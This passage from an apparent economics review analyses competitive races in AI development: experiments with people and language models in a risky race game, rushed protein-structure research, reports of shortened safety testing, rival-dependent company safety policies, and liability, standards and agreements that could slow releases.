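Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that these choices would be linked to how much risk people took in a separate gambling task. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Their choices in the gambling task barely predicted how often they chose Unsafe.

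At a maximum of 10 per cent, the unsafe share was 64.0 per cent. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. South Africans also made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with only 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent maximum. The differences between the groups were not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and gambling choices.

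The payoffs make the weak response to risk less surprising. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe shares the prize and earns 59 points. A single unsafe choice is enough to win outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that choice brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead decides the winner, which gives players a strong incentive to play unsafe at all three levels of risk.

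The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. This is consistent with a self-fulfilling race. However, Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn that it does not isolate cause and effect, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

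The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out each player's first move. When a player had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being further ahead did not make an unsafe choice less likely. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

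Under the rules, players who were behind also had a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to fear. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payoff from Unsafe without risking one. When the maximum setback risk was 90 per cent, losing could even leave a player with more points. Against an opponent who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds, a player who did the same would expect 6.8 points, while a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe afterwards would lose the race and keep 16.6.

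The experiment does not test a shared disaster, because a setback left the other player's earnings untouched. In the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that falls behind still suffers if the leader's technology fails. An experiment in which one player's unsafe choices could destroy both players' earnings would be a much better test of whether danger restrains a race.

### Language models in the same race

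In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 17 and 54 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

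The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum setback risk. The table covers five of them, and each figure is based on ten races. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
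| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the risk, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. Several models responded more strongly to the risk than people did.

Two copies of a cautious model do well in this game. If both always play Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If both always play Unsafe, each one's expected score is 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and 6.8 at 90 per cent. But a model playing itself faces a reckless opponent only if it is reckless too, so its caution in this game doesn't show that it would stay cautious against a competitor's model.

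People varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the human players. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices depended on different cues. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did.

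When one sentence in the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results therefore reflect the wording of the task as much as any settled attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but until their understanding is tested, their sensible-looking choices are weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

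Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. The unsafe share was 16, 27 and 22 per cent respectively for GPT-5-nano, and 84, 87 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither share rose or fell steadily as the groups grew. The payoffs in each round also changed with group size, so these figures cannot settle Polborn's claim that extra competitors make a race safer.

### Scientists racing to publish

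The best evidence from a real race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied more than 16,000 protein structures that university and industry scientists had deposited in the public Protein Data Bank.

The field suits the question because it has objective measures of quality. Scientists usually fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and fit a model of its shape to the resulting data. Hill and Stein combined three standard scores into one index: how detailed the data is, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles. The index measures how well a team did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

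To identify which projects were likely to attract rivals, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts that a team could have known before starting. They then compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Promising projects were about 60 per cent more likely to end up in a race with another team. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11 per cent) sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

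Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein tried several ways to separate difficulty from haste. Adjusting for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated effect by only about a tenth. The quality gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important topics cannot explain it. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

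Hill and Stein's most convincing comparison uses publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had much less reason to fear that a rival would publish first. Quality fell much less with a protein's importance in these groups than among other scientists, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if important proteins were merely harder to map. The groups also spent slightly longer on important proteins. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes scientists finish a promising project more than four months sooner and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

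Quality still fell somewhat with importance in the publicly funded groups. These groups may have competed a little too, which would make 0.4 an underestimate, or important proteins may be slightly harder to work on in ways that size does not capture. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but difficulty cannot explain this result, because Hill and Stein chose at random who read about a competitive project.

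Even among the most promising structures, only a little over 10 per cent were in an identifiable race. Teams keep their progress secret, so a scientist may hurry to beat a rival who does not exist. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. This modest penalty fits Qi's result that a small first-mover advantage can bring release dates forward a long way.

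The harm was mostly repairable, because later teams usually produced a better version of a poor structure, at a typical cost of about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since the database began in 1971. The study is therefore good evidence that competition makes people rush and skip checks, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if one mistake could end their careers or kill other people.

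### Less time for safety tests

AI companies publish no comparable measure of quality, and outsiders rarely know how long a company would test a model if it had no rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), testers once had months and now had just days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes allowed less than a week, and links the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. Some researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

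If the reports are right, this looks like the choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team gives up some safety to finish sooner. Choi and colleagues' model fits less well, because its firms either run a whole test or skip it. Shortening a test makes it less accurate, which amounts to lowering β.

OpenAI gave another explanation, that automation had made its tests faster. It was also releasing models more often by then, and a small update to a familiar model needs less testing than the first model of its kind. Both points are reasonable, but automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

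A company without rivals might also cut testing to save money. Competition would be the more likely cause of such cuts if OpenAI tested for less time when a competitor was about to release something than when its lead was large. Nobody has published the dates needed to check this.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have written policies that say when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI revised its policy in the same month as the reports about testing. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision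 publicly, and still protect the public better than that developer did. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic explained the reasoning behind such clauses in the October 2024 version of its policy. It might lower its own safeguards if another developer had already created a serious danger, because Anthropic would then add little to that danger. In the game, the loss x cancels out of a firm's decision for the same reason once its rival has released. In both cases, the argument is sound only if the two technologies would fail together or for the same reasons. A company that relied on such a clause would need to show that its model added no new danger, and OpenAI's version requires a judgement of this kind.

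These clauses may discourage recklessness rather than signal a race to the bottom. If a company announces that it will match a rival's recklessness, the rival can expect any lead from cutting corners to be short. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the prospect of such a response helps keep both firms cautious. This works only if the rival believes the threat and cares about losing its lead. If each company instead expects the others to cut corners first, the same clauses permit all of them to follow. A simpler explanation for the clauses is that a company's lawyers and managers want to keep their options open.

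Anthropic went further in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that unconditional commitment. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, requires regular risk reports with some external review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was well ahead and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. By July, the company had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix.

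Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told an interviewer that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors pressed ahead. His reasoning closely resembles how firms behave in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm that slows down alone reduces the danger only if it is ahead. In the model, however, two firms that are level can also agree, without a contract, to slow down together, whereas Anthropic's policy addresses joint slowdowns only in its recommendations for the industry.

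Besides citing competition, Anthropic said that tests often could not establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which makes a rule that depends on such levels hard to apply. The company had also always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not accept similar limits, so the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A company with investors to satisfy might have found a promise to stop inconvenient even without a competitor.

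Anthropic held back a model soon afterwards, restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. The new policy implies that a company could accept such a delay if it believed it was ahead. But Anthropic may also have restricted access because it was short of computing power or wanted to sell an expensive model to large customers first.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to very good reviews. About two weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. According to press reports, he asked for a faster, more reliable and more personal product, and postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model on 11 December.

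This is the clearest case of one company changing its plans because of another's release, but it isn't preemption, because Google had already released its product. In Qi's model, a firm in OpenAI's position has nobody left to preempt and waits until its own product is ready. OpenAI's urgency makes more sense if a company keeps its lead with customers only until the next good release. It also fits the model of Stafford and colleagues, in which a developer slightly behind may take more risk to catch up, but confirming this would require evidence that OpenAI took more risk.

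The memo is poor evidence of that. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red was not the reason for the model's release date. Delaying the agents may have postponed some dangers, since an agent that can spend money or give health advice can do more harm than one that only chats. Companies also react this way when safety is not in question. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

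The code red shows how quickly a rival's success can change a company's priorities. A company that reassigns its staff within two weeks could presumably shorten its safety tests just as quickly, leaving the public little warning.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow AI development, and the heads of three competitors expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that around the same time, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for slowing down the most advanced AI. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

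The calls fit both a self-fulfilling race, which trust could end, and a prisoner's dilemma, which would take an enforceable agreement to end. The letter's emphasis on tools and governments fits a prisoner's dilemma better, but it also fits a self-fulfilling race in which companies cannot see each other's progress.

The critics' explanation also fits the models. In the examples from Choi and colleagues' model and Qi's model, both firms earn more if both wait, whether or not they care about the public. An executive with no concern for safety could therefore support a joint slowdown, particularly one that kept new competitors out. Such a slowdown could still make the public safer, so a selfish motive would be a reason to look closely at the terms rather than reject the idea.

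A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up little by saying in November that they might slow down or hold back releases. Stronger evidence would be a company that delayed a finished model for safety reasons while a competitor was selling one just as good. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest, but as far as Anthropic knew, no competitor had the safeguards for a general release either.

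## Laws and agreements that change the timing

A government that wants to slow a race can make disasters more expensive for the firms, forbid early release, or reduce what a firm gains by entering first. Firms can also try to restrain each other by agreement. These measures affect different terms in the models, and some do less than their supporters expect.

### How much liability it takes

Setting liability at L = D/(1 + C) gives a lone firm the same incentives as society, but it does not remove the motive to preempt a rival. A higher liability can outweigh that motive. In an example from Choi and colleagues with identical technologies, perfect tests, λ = 0.55 and k = 0.9, both firms race at L = 1. When L is above 1.15, both firms waiting is also an equilibrium, and when it is above 1.47, neither firm releases early.

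When tests are imperfect, the extra liability also makes firms abandon too many products. If the test detects three out of four unsafe products, raising L from 1 to 1.47 makes firms abandon products with λ between 0.73 and 0.80, although society would gain from testing those products and releasing any that passed.

Qi finds a similar limit for a tax equal to the harm a product does. With k = 0.7, the tax delays the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 years, although a lone firm paying the same tax would wait 2.54 years. If one firm releases early and the other waits until its product is ready, the tax raises welfare from −0.02 to 0.36, which closes about half of the gap to the best possible 0.71.

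Tan asks how large a liability would have to be when a disaster hurts both players equally. In the earlier example, the winner takes a prize worth V, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent risk of a disaster that costs each player 100. Deployment benefits the two players jointly only if V is above 62.5, but each prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5. If only the player that deploys must pay a liability P after a disaster, the second figure becomes

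(10 + 0.2P)/0.8.

It reaches 62.5 when the liability P is 200, twice one player's loss from the disaster. The leader's own loss of 100 cancels out of the comparison, so the liability has to cover both players' losses.

Nobody can collect such a sum after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or kills the creditors, and a lesser disaster could bankrupt the firm. Tan therefore wants developers to put up the money before they deploy, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. That event would be deploying without an independent safety certificate, so the developer would lose the money whether or not a disaster followed.

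Tan's formula doesn't match this design because, under the formula, the developer pays only if the technology is unsafe. A player certain to forfeit its collateral would need to post only 40 to reach the same threshold, since a liability of 200 at a 20 per cent risk costs 40 on average. This makes the scheme more practical for serious but survivable disasters. For global ruin, Tan accepts that no company could raise the larger sum, and even the smaller one would be out of reach. A player that expects to win lasting dominance might also be willing to forfeit its collateral.

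### Minimum standards

A developer that loses collateral for deploying without a certificate is in effect fined for breaking a safety standard. A regulator can also enforce the standard directly by forbidding release until a product meets it. In Choi and colleagues' model, a ban on releasing untested products ends the race because firms can no longer choose the early date. They see a case for such regulation because governments have few ways to change the first-mover advantage or how similar the firms' technologies are, and because firms may race only out of fear that others will.

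In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard sets the earliest release date. The best standard is 93 per cent of attainable quality, which a product reaches after 2.64 years. Neither firm has a reason to wait beyond that point, so both release immediately. Qi also claims that welfare improves under any standard between the quality at which firms would otherwise release and this optimum. That is wrong when we include the second firm, which would have waited without a standard. The table uses Qi's example with k = 0.7.

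| Minimum quality | Quality of the two products at release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% and 91% | −0.02 |
| 45% | 45% and 91% | 0.22 |
| 46% | 46% and 46% | −0.12 |
| 60% | 60% and 60% | 0.26 |
| 93% | 93% and 93% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 99% and 99% | 0.62 |

At a standard of about 46 per cent, the second firm gains more from taking half the market immediately than from taking 30 per cent of it later, so it no longer waits. Both firms then release on the first permitted day, and the public gets two immature products instead of one. The exact figure means little, but a weak standard could plausibly have this effect by giving every firm the same starting date. In this example, a standard that is far too strict does much less damage than one that is far too lax.

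A regulator also has to be able to measure what it regulates. Qi notes that a standard may only cause delay if officials cannot define it precisely.

### Do waiting periods backfire?

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes products worse. A firm must announce that its product is finished and then wait for a fixed time, w, before releasing it. It cannot improve the product during the wait, just as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug while a regulator reviews it. Qi concludes that firms will announce exactly w earlier, so the product reaches the market on the same date as it would without the wait, but after less development.

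The proof in Qi's appendix does not support this. If f(a) is the value of having the whole market from date a with a product finished on that date, a leader that announces at a earns

e^(−0.1w) × k × f(a),

and the follower, which announces at its own best date, earns

e^(−0.1w) × (1 − k) × 0.715.

The waiting period multiplies both payoffs by the same factor, so the date at which leading and following have equal payoffs is still 0.38 years when k = 0.7. Qi divides out this factor and correctly obtains the original condition for the announcement date, but then states that the announcement comes w earlier, which does not follow.

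Qi reports that a wait of about ten weeks lowers welfare from −0.59 to −1.14. In the corrected version, firms announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same products arrive later by the length of the wait. That wait would shrink every benefit and harm by 2 per cent, so it achieves very little but doesn't backfire.

Qi's formula does fit a different case, in which firms may keep improving the product during the waiting period. They then announce earlier by the length of the wait, w, and release on the original date at the original quality, so a short wait has no effect. A wait longer than 0.38 years would constrain the firms and work like a minimum standard. Qi, however, expects any such waiting period to improve quality.

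A waiting period could still bring announcements forward if the firm earned money from the announcement itself, for example by attracting investors who cannot judge the product. The firm would receive that income immediately and sales revenue only later, so quality would matter less to it. Qi's model does not include such income or anything a regulator might learn during the wait. Qi gives China's pre-release review of generative AI services as an example of a mandatory delay, but a review that can end in refusal also imposes a standard.

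### Sharing the prize

Liability does not change the size of the prize. Tan's other main remedy lowers k by giving part of the prize to the loser. The table uses the earlier example in which the two players jointly gain from deployment only when V is above 62.5.

| Remedy | Leading beats following when V is above | Leader expects a gain when V is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Liability of 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
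| Liability of 200 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Loser gets 20% of the prize | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| Loser gets 40% of the prize | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Liability moves the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it, upwards but does not eliminate it, although Tan says that either remedy can. With a liability of 200, a player may still deploy at a V of 70 and expect to lose 14, because it would lose 20 by following. Liability does stop players from deploying when their joint payoff is negative. Sharing 40 per cent of the prize does this too, and also eliminates the region.

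The required share rises with the danger, from 40 per cent to 47 per cent if a disaster costs each player 400. At 50 per cent, each player would rather follow, because the follower gets the same prize without paying for deployment. Tan accepts some excess delay in case the danger is greater than estimated.

The benefit of partly reducing the first-mover advantage depends on the kind of race. In Choi and colleagues' example, the race ends once k falls below 0.61. In Qi's example, reducing k from 0.7 to 0.6 postpones the first release by only four months.

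A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams trade safety for speed. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. Suppose also that the firms value a donated dollar at 80 per cent of a dollar that the winner keeps. If both pledge 45 per cent of the prize, the leader can take complete precautions. Its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.91, and its rival's from 0.30 to 0.64.

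Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from signing the clause when the race is more dangerous, because safety is then worth more to them. A leader that can already take complete precautions without losing its lead has no selfish reason to sign. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no firm could leave the commitment to others.

These results depend on how much the firms value the donations. If a firm pledges a share τ and regards a donation as d times as bad as a disaster, its effective enmity is

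e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

A firm that cares only about its own profit gets nothing from a donation, so d = 1 and enmity stays at e however much the firms pledge. The clause then reduces the winner's and the loser's payoffs in the same proportion and makes neither firm more careful. To make such firms more careful, the money would have to go to the losing competitor, as in Tan's scheme.

Bova and colleagues argue that pledges are credible because firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning each other's capabilities. But they compare having a clause with having none while the race is still on. In the example, a firm that has already won safely is better off keeping the whole prize, and by then it may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

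### Open models and the risk of similarity

Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Customers with a cheap alternative depend less on the first firm, so k falls. They also want governments to limit how similar AI systems become, and the two aims may conflict. Competitors that build on the same open model may inherit the same flaws. That would raise the correlation ρ, which strengthens the incentive to race.

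In the example with perfect tests, λ = 0.55 and k = 0.9, two firms with unrelated technologies can wait together, because the gain from preemption (0.081) is smaller than the loss from releasing early alone (0.10). If both adopt a shared open model, k falls to 0.8 but their technologies become identical. The gain from preemption then rises to 0.135, and early release becomes dominant. The open model would have to bring k below 0.68 to weaken the incentive.

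This conflict largely disappears when products are probably safe, because correlation hardly affects the race in this case. At λ = 0.01, reducing k from 0.9 to 0.896 offsets a change from unrelated to identical technologies. Open models would therefore reduce the pressure to race when products are probably safe, though developers cannot withdraw them if they prove dangerous.

Qi also objects that a firm trailing its rivals may give its model away to weaken their advantage, and that a leader expecting this may release sooner to profit while it can. Qi's example of such a giveaway is Meta's open release of its Llama models. The faster releases that followed are weak evidence that leaders respond this way, because many other things were also speeding up AI development.

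*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each is fully exposed to the danger it adds, because its findings advance everyone. In the paper's main case, the laboratories slow to the pace that a common rule would set, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. Private research or even a short delay in publishing would bring back part of the contest. The result also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings too.

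### When a delay does harm

The measures discussed so far all aim to postpone releases, which is a mistake when firms already wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other. In an example with identical technologies, λ = k = 0.6 and δ = L = 1, consumers gain as much as firms (C = 1) and a disaster costs society 2. If the test detects only 65 per cent of unsafe products, one firm is willing to go first, and early release is worth 0.40 to society. A ban on early release would reduce that value to 0.11, because the public would lose a period's benefit from a safe product and the weak test would still let many unsafe ones through.

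If the test detects 75 per cent, neither firm goes first anyway, but a ban would still prevent one firm from paying the other to go first.

The ban makes society worse off only if a disaster would do limited harm. At 65 per cent detection, society is better off with the ban once the harm exceeds about 3.2. There is therefore still a case for delay when the risks are catastrophic, but a strict rule for ordinary products could prevent useful experiments.

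A limited release may provide the information with less harm. In Qi's staged-release extension, harm is proportional to the number of users, and the firm can withdraw the product if early results are bad. Competition discourages small trials because a firm that serves few customers leaves the rest to its rival. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every firm to start with one.

### Approval in two stages

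Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a policy that, as Choi and colleagues summarise it, governs experimentation first and then public release. It addresses possible disagreement between developers and regulators about the risk.

In the earlier example with L = 4 and a test that detects 75 per cent of unsafe products, no single liability suits both a developer who shares the regulator's estimate of λ = 0.4 and an optimist who puts it at 0.1. If the regulator instead requires a test and allows release after a clean result, both developers find it worthwhile to comply. The optimist expects a payoff of 0.8 and the other developer expects 0.2. The regulator estimates a 14 per cent risk after a clean test, which is low enough to justify release.

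The rule relies on the regulator's judgement. If the optimist is right, compulsory testing reduces its payoff by 0.6, because immediate release would have been worth 1.4. The proposal comes from a model with one developer. With two, a common testing stage would also prevent either from releasing early to take customers.

### Agreements between firms

In Qi's example with k = 0.7, each firm earns 0.358 if both wait until 2.40 years and 0.215 if they race. Both would agree to wait, but an unenforced promise has no effect when they compete only once, because a firm that releases a day early earns 0.501.

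Suppose instead that the firms compete over a series of equally valuable products, and that if either breaks the agreement, both race on every later product. A firm that cheats gains 0.143 once and loses 0.143 on each later product. The agreement holds if each product counts at least half as much to the firm as the one before it. A larger first-mover advantage increases the gain from cheating and the later losses equally, so it doesn't make cooperation harder here, as Qi argues it does. The agreement weakens if a firm believes the next product will settle the race for good, because there would be no later product on which to punish cheating.

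Product releases are public, so an agreement on release dates is fairly easy to check. An agreement about testing or internal development is much harder to verify, and slow detection of violations can make restraint impossible. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and having independent auditors inspect developers' safety work. If these checks show that a rival is years behind, the leader can stop worrying about preemption. Near the end of the race, they could have the opposite effect, because a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out its own unready system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

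In the main case of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule that delays highly advanced AI by at most a year cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. A voluntary pledge to go at the same slower pace would not hold, according to the paper, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

Competition law makes such agreements risky for firms. An agreement to delay release restricts what customers can buy, much as a cartel does, and in Qi's example it raises each firm's profit by two-thirds. The paper cites US Justice Department guidance under which officials assess qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm to competition. It supports treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption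 would be harmless.

The authorities have good reason to be wary of letting firms coordinate, because the firms will choose what is best for themselves. In the example where both firms hold back to learn from each other, they would release early if allowed to coordinate. If society loses 3 in a disaster, early release would lower its expected payoff from about 0.01 to −0.20. An exemption limited to agreements on more testing or later release would avoid this.

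Encouraging new competitors can also conflict with safety. If followers split what the leader leaves, adding a third firm to Qi's example makes the first release earlier, at 0.17 years instead of 0.38. But in Polborn's model extra competitors make firms more careful, so this is not a general argument against competition policy.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard. According to Qi, suppliers of high-risk AI systems must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. Work on the technical standards has fallen behind schedule, and in May 2026 Choi and colleagues noted that the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the Act until 2027.

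In Qi's model, a standard that takes effect after a product's planned release does not improve that product. If the rules exempted products already on sale, a known starting date would give firms a reason to release just before it. The Act also covers only the European market, so a firm can still gain its lead elsewhere.

Qi describes California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, as a transparency law that requires disclosures but no test of quality, unlike SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 therefore changes neither the first-mover advantage nor the permitted release date. It could help indirectly if the disclosures let firms see that their rivals are taking precautions, because the reciprocity that Han and colleagues studied depends on firms seeing this.

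The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems, which supports a 2 June executive order. If such a review stays confidential, a firm cannot easily tell whether its rivals face the same delay.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order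 and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials have since met the signatories. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

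Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to the Accord and concludes that it will not slow the race. The Accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. But it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

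Audits could still reduce the risk by making laboratories do more safety work. Suppose that, in the model's main case, audits raise the share of computing power each laboratory uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The laboratories respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety work and a common limit on capability research, the probability would be 4 per cent.

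The model probably exaggerates this response, because its laboratories lose no revenue when they take computing power away from customers. Each laboratory also chooses one research share for the whole race, so it cannot react to what an audit reveals about a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such reactions make mutual restraint possible. The Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. If the companies shared the results with one another, audits might slow the race more than they can in Gan's model. But the companies would still have to agree on a pace, and the regular meetings on standards that they have promised already raise questions under competition law.
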